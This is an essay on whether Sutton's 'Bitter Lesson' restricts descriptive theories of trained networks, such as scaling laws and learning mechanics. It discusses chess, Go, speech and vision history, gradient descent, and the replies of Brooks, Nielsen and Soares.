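# Does the Bitter Lesson Apply to Theories That Describe Learned Systems?

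## Sutton's essay and the question it leaves open

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, published the essay *The Bitter Lesson* in 2019. The lesson he draws from 70 years of artificial intelligence research is that general methods which use growing computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain, and by a large margin. He attributes this ultimately to the falling price of computation. He argues that researchers plan as if their computing power will stay the same, when vastly more becomes available soon after the typical project ends.

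Sutton rests the lesson on four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to give their agents built-in knowledge, which is human knowledge of a task that designers write into a system. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation by search and learning. Search means working through many possible continuations before choosing one, and learning means adjusting a program's internal numbers from examples or experience.

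### The four cases

Sutton's chess example is the 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by a program that relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game took it badly, and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. The program, IBM's Deep Blue, is a rather awkward example because it also relied on chess knowledge. In *Deep Blue*, its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. Its evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead, had over 8,000 features, including pawn structure and king safety. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the builders judged its search acceptable and spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function.

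Twenty years later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported a cleaner result in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, started from random play with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program full of handcrafted chess features. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so the extra computation had gone into training, where 5,000 specialised processors generated the practice games, and not into looking further ahead.

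Sutton tells much the same story about Go. He says researchers first put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and that this work proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched at scale and learned a value function (an estimate of who is winning) by playing themselves. The record supports him well. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 began its training on the moves of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the human games, and after three days of training their AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0. Their later match between a larger AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master is the closest any of the four cases comes to a controlled comparison, because Master had the same algorithm and architecture but used human data and features. Zero won 89 games to 11.

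Sutton's speech recognition example is a competition that DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of an unseen chain of states, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The statistical methods won, and Sutton regards deep learning as the latest step in the same direction.

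*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, co-written by two participants, Raj Reddy and James Baker, gives more detail. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended using many more sources of knowledge, on six levels from acoustics to meaning. The Hearsay system did this with semi-independent modules, each concentrating on its own area of expertise. The Dragon and Harpy systems used a single, simpler modelling principle, and Harpy met DARPA's target of 1,000 words by the 1976 deadline, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Dragon and Harpy dropped the human rules that were supposed to fill in Newell's levels but kept the levels themselves, each as a hidden Markov process nested inside the next.

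Sutton writes only a few lines about computer vision. Early methods looked for edges, generalized cylinders (simple solids from which to assemble a shape) or SIFT features (hand-designed summaries of small image patches). Modern networks discard these, keep only convolution and certain invariances, and perform much better. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) agrees that the data-driven models won by a wide margin, but adds that the older field lacked a proper empirical methodology for testing its methods, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the newer models' advantage. Convolution also relies on human knowledge. It applies the same small filter at every position, which makes sense if a cat in the left corner of a picture is the same kind of thing as a cat in the right. Silver and colleagues make a similar point about Go, whose rules are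 the same all over the board and therefore suit a convolutional network better than the rules of chess do.

Sutton picked his four cases to illustrate his thesis, so they cannot establish the "always" in his second observation. But they are large cases from fields with little in common, and in each one, task knowledge that designers had written into the program lost ground.

### How training works

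AlphaZero is a learned system: its behaviour comes mainly from training and not from rules written by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterise such systems by four components. The architecture is the fixed form of the network, a composition of simple mathematical operations $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large network has billions. The data are the examples. The objective is a single number, the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, that measures how badly the network does on the data with its present weights. The last component is the update rule, which changes the weights so as to bring the loss down. In its plainest form, gradient descent, it reads

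$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The rule moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training a network means starting from random weights and repeating this step a very large number of times.

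A network with just one weight can learn an answer that nobody wrote into the program. Suppose the network computes $wx$ and the data consist of one example with input 2 and desired output 6, so the squared error is $(6-2w)^2$. At $w=1$, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves $w$ to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and reduces the loss to 0.64. A second step brings $w$ to 2.92, close to the exact answer of 3, and the loss below 0.03.

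Real cases differ in size and in their input, output, data and loss. AlphaGo Zero's input is a board position, and its output is a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its data come from games against itself. The loss compares the estimate with the actual result, and the move probabilities with those produced by a search. For a language model, the data are text, and the usual objective is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

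### Building in, designing a method, describing

The pawn-structure rule in a chess program is a good example of built-in knowledge. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring a position by adding up the values of the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on) and subtracting half a point for every doubled, backward or isolated pawn. A doubled pawn shares its file with another pawn of its own colour, and an isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on the files beside it. Chess players had long known that such pawns were weak, and Shannon put this knowledge into a formula, with a penalty that he called his own rough estimate. Pawn structure was still among Stockfish's handcrafted features when AlphaZero played it. The rule is useful only for chess, so it wouldn't help a program play Go.

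Designing a general learning method is different work. The update rule above contains nothing specific to chess. Silver and colleagues used the same network architecture and algorithm settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so only the method is general. Sutton doesn't object to this kind of human ingenuity, because he wants researchers to build in only the methods that can make discoveries.

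Other research describes what a learning method produces. A scaling law, for example, is an empirical formula that relates a model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. In the basic form, the error above a fixed minimum falls as a power of one of these quantities, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the best-known example. They trained many language models, mostly transformers (the architecture that most language models share), from under a thousand weights to 1.5 billion, and measured the loss on text held back from training. Where the model was of the best size for its budget and data were plentiful, they found

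$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent and $C_c$ a constant. Ten times the computation thus multiplies the loss by about 0.89. To halve it would take about a million times as much, if the trend held that far, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected it to flatten at some point before the loss reached zero. They also warned that $C_c$ depends on the vocabulary and on how one cuts text into tokens, and has no fundamental meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

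This formula can describe language models without anyone building it into them. The same is true of any descriptive theory, which is a set of testable claims about how learned systems form or behave. A claim can be built-in knowledge or description, depending on how people use it. "Isolated pawns are weak" is built-in knowledge when a programmer gives it a coefficient, but it is descriptive when a researcher asks whether a network trained only by self-play learns to treat isolated pawns as a weakness. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", Silver and colleagues used human knowledge descriptively. They recorded when the standard corner sequences of professional Go first appeared in training, and found that the program understood "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training. They needed human Go concepts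 to state that finding, but using those concepts to describe the program did not make it weaker.

### Where the question lies

The chess features, Go knowledge, phoneme rules and edge detectors in Sutton's essay are all knowledge that researchers built into their systems. None of his cases involves a theory that only describes a trained system. The lesson his evidence supports is therefore about building knowledge in, and it has no direct bearing on describing what a system has learned. But some of his sentences seem to go further, especially a passage near the end against looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. A reader who takes that passage literally might conclude that a simple theory of what a network has learned is as misguided as a hand-written rule about pawns.

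Much current work would then be in trouble. Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of the training process and its aggregate results is already emerging, and they propose calling it learning mechanics. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight and gradient, and say the difficulty comes from how complex the interactions between components are. They want such a theory partly for practical reasons, such as reducing trial and error in design, and partly for safety, because a technology that nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate.

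The answer also matters to agent theorists. Agent theory is the mathematical study of systems that choose actions to reach goals. Theorists can study how an ideal agent would choose without considering training, but the agents that companies now build get their dispositions from data, an objective and an update rule. If description is exempt from the bitter lesson, theorists can rebuild their subject around the mathematics of learned systems and ask which goals and habits of choice a given kind of training tends to produce. If description is not exempt, doing so would repeat the chess researchers' mistake, with a theory of the network in place of a theory of the game.

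Even if descriptive theories are clearly exempt from the bitter lesson, the exemption might matter little. According to the obsolescence argument, a descriptive theory loses its value once builders replace the data, architecture or training method it assumed. On this view, a theory of today's networks will be abandoned like the handcrafted chess features, but because the networks it describes have been replaced rather than because a stronger method outperformed it.

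## What the essay says about theories of minds

Sutton ends the essay with two general points. The first is about the power of search and learning, and the second, which fills the last paragraph, is about minds. He writes that the actual contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should give up looking for "simple ways to think about the contents of minds". His examples are simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He argues that these are all part of the outside world and that designers should not build them in, because their complexity is endless. Designers should instead build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. These methods must be able to find good approximations, but Sutton wants the methods, not researchers, to search for them. He wants agents that can discover as people do, and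 he argues that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see "how the discovering process can be done".

Readers can take this paragraph in three ways. On a narrow reading, Sutton warns only against building simple theories into AI systems. On a broad reading, he thinks simple theories of what minds contain are hopeless, whoever makes them and for whatever purpose. On an intermediate reading, he thinks researchers should give up on simple theories of what a system has learned, but should want theories of how it learns.

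### The wording

The surrounding sentences favour the narrow reading. Sutton uses "build in" or a variant of it three times after the sentence about contents, each time to advise designers. The paragraph before the two general points is also about design, and in it he concludes that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run. Read narrowly, the last paragraph follows from his four cases of built-in knowledge.

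Sutton's sentence is also odd because it gives simple ways to think about space as an example of simple ways to think about the contents of minds. A geometer can think about space without thinking about minds, unlike a psychologist who studies how people remember routes. The example makes sense if Sutton means a designer who works out a simple account of space to give to a machine, where it would become part of the contents of the machine's mind. Like the psychologist, a researcher who examines a finished network is studying contents that are already there.

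The best evidence for the broad reading is that Sutton wrote about finding ways to think, when he could have written "stop trying to build in simple ideas". His reason also seems to reach beyond design, because if the contents of minds are endlessly complex, they are just as complex for someone who only wants to describe them. A narrow reader has to treat the sentence as a loose first version of the advice that follows it. That is plausible in a two-page essay on a personal website, but it still counts against the narrow reading.

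Still, endless complexity isn't enough to support the broad reading. Sutton grants that learning methods can find good approximations to the world. A trained network is one of these approximations, and it has a finite number of weights however complex the world is, so researchers can try to approximate the network in turn. Its complexity may rule out a short and complete account, but not a short account of one aspect. For example, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a language model's loss from two constants and the amount of computation used to train it, with no information about what the model has learned.

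Symmetries are the weakest of Sutton's examples, since a symmetry can be both simple and exactly true. In his notes on the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen reports a comment by the physicist Kyle Cranmer that problems in lattice field theory, which represents quantum fields on a grid of points, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when the designer enforces the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. If they are right, "endless" overstates the complexity of at least one of Sutton's four examples, and his advice against building them in has exceptions.

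The intermediate reading rests on the essay's last sentence. Sutton objects there that built-in discoveries hide the discovering process, so he presumably wants to see it, which sounds like a wish for a theory of learning. But "how the discovering process can be done" might only mean how to build a machine that discovers, which an engineer can sometimes do without much theory. The sentence alone doesn't settle which he meant, so his other writings help.

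### What Sutton has said about theory elsewhere

Long before the essay, Sutton thought of built-in knowledge as a substitute for theory. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001), he complained that his field applauded complex systems that worked mainly because their designers had some insight into a particular problem. He called this part of an "anti-theoretic" engineering stance. He also objected on practical grounds that a system that depends on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

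In a companion piece of the same week, he proposed a principle of verification: an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. A database may contain the sentence "birds have wings" but cannot check it, so people have to find and correct every error. This is a good argument against filling a machine with facts by hand, but it has little force against a descriptive theory. The people who propose a theory of a network can check it against the network, which will keep working even if the theory is wrong.

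In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) describe Sutton's later research programme as "oriented toward basic understanding of computational intelligence". They want agents whose initial design is as simple and general as possible, and which become complex only through long interaction with a complex world. The simplicity is thus in the process rather than the contents. They cite *The Bitter Lesson* on the limits of using human input and domain knowledge to improve an AI's performance, so Sutton himself reads the essay narrowly here.

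He was even more emphatic in his talks that year. According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), he told an audience at the University of Alberta that understanding intelligence is "a grand scientific prize" that may soon be within reach. The abstract of his talk at the Prague Computer Science Seminar (2022) describes it as the greatest scientific prize in human history.

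Sutton is less clear about what he means by understanding. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he contrasted replication with design. He said that people can produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers of an intelligent machine understand how it works and can therefore change it. Designers do understand the learning method, since somebody has to write it down, but it is much less obvious that they understand what the machine then learns. The designers of AlphaGo Zero knew its algorithm completely, but they had to go through its training record to find out when it had learned about ladders.

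In the same interview, Sutton made one remark that does count against theories of present systems. He told Patel that large language models are not a good way to do science because they are so complex and uncontrolled, and nobody really knows what information they have taken in. This is a fair complaint about commercial models whose training text outsiders cannot inspect, but it applies less to a model that a researcher trains on known text, recording its weights as it learns.

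More recently, Sutton has restated the lesson without mentioning the contents of minds. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he describes a post in which he tried to state it in 26 words. As he recalls it, researchers should not let human knowledge distract them and should concentrate on learning methods that scale with computation. He told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years. An observation about which programs won gives little reason to rule out a kind of research that none of those programs depended on.

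### Three test cases

A law of how gradient descent behaves is the easiest case. Take the network with one weight from the earlier example, with input 2 and desired output 6. Its gradient is $8(w-3)$, so each step of gradient descent gives

$$w^{(t+1)} - 3 = (1 - 8\eta)\,(w^{(t)} - 3).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the right answer shrinks to a fifth at every step, which is why the weight went from 1 to 2.6 and then to 2.92. The weight converges to the answer for any learning rate between 0 and 0.25. Above 0.25, each step overshoots the answer by more than the one before. Changing the desired output to 10 changes the answer to 5, but doesn't change the factor $1-8\eta$ or the limit of 0.25.

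This law describes how the network learns, and it holds whatever answer the network is learning. The complexity of the contents of minds is therefore no objection to it, and Sutton's warning does not apply to it even on the broad reading. The law does depend partly on the data, though. If the input is 3 instead of 2, the 8 in the formula becomes 18 and the limit on the learning rate falls to about 0.11. A theory of the learning process may therefore have to include some description of the data, which come from Sutton's endlessly complex world.

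Sutton works on laws of this kind himself. The first step of the Alberta Plan is a network almost as simple as this one, a weighted sum of fixed inputs whose right answer drifts over time. An expert now chooses a single learning rate for all the weights, and Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm to set a separate rate for each. They say that essential questions remain open even in this setting, such as the effect of rescaling the inputs as they arrive. They plan to deal with each issue fully in the simplest setting where it arises before moving on to harder settings, as a theorist would.

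Sutton has also made a much bolder claim about gradient descent. In the interview with Patel, he said that it will find a solution to the problems it has seen, but that when several solutions fit, nothing in the algorithm favours one that works well on new problems. He thinks that when networks do generalise well, researchers have kept adjusting them until they did. Patel doubted this and pointed to language models that had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving olympiad problems. Sutton replied that if only one solution covers all the problems of a kind, finding it is not generalisation. He may be wrong about gradient descent, but his claim is a descriptive theory because it is a testable statement about what a training method produces.

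The readings disagree most clearly about claims of how a model represents space. Suppose a researcher finds that a language model contains a rough map, in the sense that two numbers calculated from its internal activity give the latitude and longitude of any city in its input. On the narrow reading, Sutton would object only if somebody built the map into the next model. On the broad reading, the researcher has made the mistake Sutton describes, since space is the first item on his list. On the intermediate reading, the finding may be true, but it is one of countless such facts, and the researcher would do better to ask how training produced it.

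Sutton's later thinking on this point is called the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. He told Sequoia Capital that this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Every agent must therefore use approximations that suit its part of the world. Because the right abstractions depend on the world, no one can say what they are, and the agent has to learn them. His design for an agent, described in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, therefore specifies how the agent forms abstractions but not which ones will result. The agent follows five steps, from constructing a feature to planning with what it has learned about reaching it.

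This is an argument against choosing an agent's abstractions in advance. The researcher with the map is studying a model that has already been trained and has already formed its abstractions. But the hypothesis gives some reason to expect that such findings will be local to the system studied. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, said in the same interview that copies of a single design would learn different things from different experiences. He added that two of the largest systems in the world could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. That rules out a complete model of a system by anything of its own size, but a map with two numbers per city is far from a complete model. Experiments are needed to determine whether findings about what a system has learned are local, since two networks trained on much the same text might well end up with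 the same map.

The big world hypothesis is itself a simple, general statement about minds, and it can be a starting point for mathematics. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) build a formal theory on it in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*.

The rational-agent model is harder to classify. It is a deliberately simple way to think about a mind, treating a system as having a goal and choosing the actions that it expects to serve that goal best. Sutton relies on it constantly, even though "multiple agents" is on his list. In a short 2020 commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, he calls a system goal-achieving if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep a temperature, while the technician who repairs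 it does best to think about its parts. On this view, whether an object has a goal depends on its relation to the observer. Andy Matuschak's notes on Sutton, *Rich Sutton*, link this view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

In a 2000 note, Sutton proposed that much if not most of what people know consists of predictions that depend on the present state, a way of behaving, and an event that ends the wait. He uses examples like "Go to the corner and a bus will come within an hour." In 2025 he told Patel that the content of knowledge is statements about the stream of sensations, actions and rewards that makes up an agent's life. This is a simple way to think about the contents of minds, and he offered it six years after telling people to stop looking for one, so he cannot believe the broad reading. He seems willing to theorise about the form that knowledge takes, but not to list what an agent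 will know.

This helps with only half of the rational-agent model. "The system acts as though it were maximising something" is a claim about form, and Sutton makes such claims himself. "The system wants its users to approve of it" describes what a particular course of training has produced, and is more like the map. The question of what the system wants hardly comes up in the Alberta Plan, because the reward defines the agent's ultimate goal. It becomes pressing if the goals a system acquires can differ from those its designers intended.

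### What the text leaves open

The essay's last paragraph is best read as restricting only what researchers build into AI systems. Its practical advice and the history behind it are both about what people build in, and Sutton himself cites the essay in that sense. The intermediate reading is right that he hopes for a theory of how agents discover things. It also holds that simple theories of learned contents are not worth having, but that claim depends on one clause and on a premise about complexity that only partly supports it. Sutton never says whether an outside observer could find such a theory, or whether a trained system's goals belong with its contents or with its general form.

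He also never says whether progress in AI will bring understanding with it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, addressed that question in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Soares agrees that the bitter lesson doesn't show that there is nothing to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally. He thinks it suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to be one that reveals little about how they work. Early AI researchers tried to develop a working theory of cognition and failed, and most of their successors have stopped trying and instead train very large networks on very large amounts of data.

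This is a claim about incentives, and the history in Sutton's essay lends it some support. AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program without its designers needing an account of what it knew. Scaling laws are a partial exception because they came out of work on large models, but they predict how much error a model will make, not how it solves a problem. Two readers, one of them Shankar Sivarajan, commented under the essay that it is strange to say AI became less scientific just when researchers had working systems to study. One of them cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data while improving their gliders. The comparison fits in part, but the brothers needed that data to fly, and Soares worries that AI builders can get more powerful systems without collecting the equivalent.

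Soares's view of what an observer would find inside a network is fairly close to Sutton's. He predicts "an incredible mess" of coincidences and hacks. But he thinks people could untangle it and that they need to, because he considers the chances of giving very capable systems the right goals quite dim without some science of artificial minds. He also expects that whoever untangles the mess will see how to make the system more capable, probably before they see how to direct it. If he is right, builders would soon put a description of what a network has learned to use.

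## Why built-in knowledge falls behind, and whether a description can

If builders use descriptions of trained networks, those descriptions might fall behind as handcrafted chess features did. Whether they would depends on why the features fell behind, and Sutton's essay gives three quite different reasons.

One reason built-in knowledge falls behind is that it limits how well a system can perform, so its benefits level off. Shannon's penalty for isolated pawns is wrong in some positions, and a faster computer doesn't correct it. Another reason is that built-in knowledge complicates methods, which makes them worse at using extra computation. In a speech recogniser made of separate expert modules, such as Hearsay, more computation can speed up each module, but people still have to work out how to improve the modules.

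The remaining reason is that researchers have to divide their time between using knowledge and using computation, and they become attached to whichever approach they have invested in. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to.

### An invented example

Suppose two programs do the same task. One has a lot of built-in knowledge and the other learns by a general method. Let $C$ be the computation each program gets, in units of what a typical project can afford today, and measure error on a scale where 0 is perfect. All the numbers here are invented:

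$$E_{\text{hand}}(C) = 0.20 + 0.30\,C^{-0.5}, \qquad E_{\text{general}}(C) = C^{-0.25}.$$

| Computation $C$ | Error of the hand-built program | Error of the general program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.203 | 0.10 |

A researcher limited to $C=1$ would be right to choose the hand-built program, which has half the error. It still has the lower error with a hundred times the computation. The two errors are equal when $0.30x^2 - x + 0.20 = 0$, where $x = C^{-0.25}$. This gives $x \approx 0.214$ and $C \approx 480$. (The other solution lies far below $C=1$.) Beyond that point the general program has the lower error, and by $C=10{,}000$ its error is about half that of the hand-built program.

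The hand-built program loses because its error includes a constant 0.20 that computation cannot remove. Without that constant, it would have the lower error at every $C$ in the table. At $C = 10{,}000$, its error would be 0.003, compared with 0.10 for the general program. The rest of its error shrinks faster than the general program's error as computation increases.

Complication would affect the exponent instead. Suppose the hand-built program's error were $0.30\,C^{-0.1}$, with no constant. The error could then approach zero as computation increased, but so slowly that the general program would overtake the hand-built one near $C = 3{,}100$.

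Lost time instead affects the general program. If so many researchers worked on the hand-built program that the general one was stuck at $2\,C^{-0.25}$, the original crossing would move from 480 to about 9,400. Lost time therefore delays the crossing and does not help cause it.

### The same test for a description

The two formulas above are descriptions. If the programs were real, the formulas would be scaling laws, and writing them down would not change either program's error. A descriptive theory adds no constant or complication to a system unless somebody uses the theory to design the system. Design choices based on the theory can have either fault, as any others can.

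Descriptive theory does take time from other work, since a theorist who spends a year on scaling laws can't spend it on a better learning algorithm. But so does all research, including work on a general method that fails. Sutton's complaint about speech recognition was that the researchers' effort became worthless once computation was plentiful. Effort on a descriptive theory keeps its value if the theory stays true and someone has a use for it.

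A description fails by making false predictions. Suppose an observer measures the hand-built program only at $C=1$ and $C=4$, where its errors are 0.50 and 0.35. A pure power law, $0.50\,C^{-0.257}$, fits both points exactly. It predicts an error of 0.047 at $C=10{,}000$, but the real error is 0.203, more than four times as high. The false prediction doesn't make the program perform any worse. One more measurement, at $C=100$, would have exposed the mistake. Growing computation can therefore hurt a description too, by taking a system to sizes at which nobody has tested the formula.

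A good description therefore needs to state the conditions under which its predictions hold. Simon and colleagues make this a requirement for learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training, which they expect to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases. If they are right, growth in computation should mostly help the theory, because it would then apply to more of the systems people care about. Built-in knowledge, by contrast, helped most when computation was scarce.

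A descriptive theory can even start from the bitter lesson. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) accepts Sutton's premise that the world is endlessly complex and that general learners contain no knowledge of their task. The paper argues that the form in which data reach such a learner is therefore essentially arbitrary and unrelated to the task's structure, so it treats that form as random and models the data statistically.

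### How strong the mechanism is

Sutton's essay doesn't give a date for the crossing. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean 5, 20 or 100 years, so the essay is no guide to the best method for the next decade. On the invented curves, the wait depends heavily on the constant. If affordable computation doubles every two years, the crossing at 480 comes after about 18 years. If, for example, better chess knowledge cuts the constant from 0.20 to 0.10, the crossing moves to about 8,800 and takes 26 years. With a constant of 0.02, it takes 45 years.

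Deep Blue is Nielsen's main example of a system from before the crossing. He calls it a hybrid, and many of its chess features came from experts who had analysed its predecessors' losses. For example, a rook is normally worth more on a file with no pawns in its way, but Deep Blue gave it about half of that bonus if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn, because the file might soon open. According to its builders, this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov in 1997. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced a program that used AlphaZero's approach on 1997 hardware. If so, the builders were right to spend the year before the rematch on chess knowledge, even though that knowledge had no long-term future.

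Some built-in knowledge is exactly right, so it has no constant to hold it back. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators, and that in factoring whole numbers, human insight into algorithms has brought far more progress than faster chips. Some symmetries are exact too. In the remark on lattice field theory that Nielsen quotes, Kyle Cranmer adds that a network without these symmetries built in seems to need much more data and computation to learn the same thing, perhaps exponentially more. If the gap is exponential, the general method may never catch up on any computer that people can afford.

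The evidence from chemistry is mixed. A neural force field is a network that predicts the forces between atoms. Some designers build in the fact that these forces rotate with the molecule. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, reports that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted scaling laws to force fields with and without this symmetry. The scaling exponent depended on the architecture, and the symmetric networks kept their advantage as scale grew. At least over the sizes tested, this is a counterexample to the claim that built-in knowledge makes methods worse at using computation.

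The *Spiers Memorial Lecture* (2024), on AI in chemistry and materials science, describes language models that write out the coordinates of atoms as plain text, with no geometry built in. These models compare favourably with more hand-tailored methods for predicting crystal structures. The lecture still defends hand-designed algorithms for the near term, partly because faster simulations can generate the data that general models will need. Work on hand-designed algorithms would then help general models, contrary to what Sutton expects.

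There is less evidence than one might expect that complication does harm. *SimpleEvol* (2026) is about systems in which a language model writes and improves problem-solving procedures. It argues that elaborate human-designed machinery around the model does not reliably help, and that simpler frameworks may let improvements in the model directly improve the results. But it cites the bitter lesson as a reason to expect this, so its argument partly relies on Sutton's claim and is only a partial test of it.

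The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that human ingenuity has moved rather than disappeared, because people still design the network, choose how to train it and label the data. His example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Brooks says that collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach a network this would build in knowledge just as surely as programming it directly.

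Brooks is right that labels carry human knowledge, as did the human games AlphaGo learned from. His argument also weakens Sutton's point about lost time, since general methods take up a great deal of researchers' time too. It weakens the point about limits less, because choosing a network's size doesn't build in any assumption about isolated pawns, so it needn't leave an error that computation can't remove. Brooks counts all human effort against a method, while Sutton objects only to using that effort to build in knowledge.

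Brooks also objects that computation may stop getting cheaper. He cites computer architects who say that the doubling time for a single chip is stretching from one year to twenty. With a twenty-year doubling time, the crossing in the invented example would take almost 180 years. Nielsen agrees that Moore's law is slowing, but he guesses that computing power per unit of cost may still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He also expects organisations to pay far more to train a single network, which would increase the available computation even if its price doesn't fall.

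Built-in knowledge can therefore fall behind, but only if it is wrong or incomplete and computation grows enough for the defect to matter.

### Descriptions found by machines

A second form of the lesson applies to the work of describing trained networks. If machines rather than people should search for approximations to the world, as Sutton wants, perhaps they should also search for descriptions of trained networks, which are part of the world. Human theorists would then lose to automated ones, as people who designed chess features by hand lost to self-play.

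Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, make this argument explicitly, and they have results to support it. They want to predict how accurately a language model will do on a particular test later in its training. The usual tool is a logistic scaling law, an S-shaped curve that turns the model's average loss $\bar{\ell}$ into an accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(\bar{\ell}-L_0)}} + b.$$

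Researchers fit the four constants $a$, $k$, $L_0$ and $b$ separately for each test. Hu and colleagues replaced the formula with NeuNeu, a network of 19.5 million weights. They trained it on the records of 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 data sets, with results on 66 tests. For a new run, NeuNeu takes as input the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gives to some 256,000 individual tokens of text, and it forecasts the accuracies for the remaining 80%.

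NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the logistic law. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better 76.6% of the time, and the logistic law did so 63.7% of the time. The gap was widest on unfamiliar models, including one that was not a pure transformer. On these models, the hand-made formulas had about four times the error they had on new runs of familiar models.

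The comparison between NeuNeu and the logistic law doesn't only test machine descriptions against human ones, because the two use different information. NeuNeu is given the new model's accuracy so far, while the law is given the model's true average loss at the later date, which Hu and colleagues regard as a strict advantage. They attribute about 90% of the improvement to replacing the formula with a network that takes the earlier accuracies as input, so some of it may come from the extra information and not from the network's flexibility. A learned forecaster also isn't always better, since LC-PFN, an earlier network trained to extend learning curves in general, did only about as well as the logistic law.

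Even so, the formula is limited too. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, but accuracy on some tests gets worse and then better as models grow. On those tests the formula, like the constant 0.20, has an error that no amount of data will remove. So when people use a description to forecast and score it against other forecasting systems, it can fall behind for the reason Sutton gave.

Researchers still use hand-made formulas in this work. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov fitted ordinary power laws when only the model size or only the amount of data varied. With one exception, the mean squared error of these fits was at least five times smaller than that of exponential curves. For a prediction that involved both quantities, they used a small three-layer network instead of the usual formula. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead offers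 a more elaborate formula for several quantities that vary together, and reports that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than other formulas. AI agents also search for scaling laws, and *SLDBench v2* (2026) is a benchmark for how well they do it.

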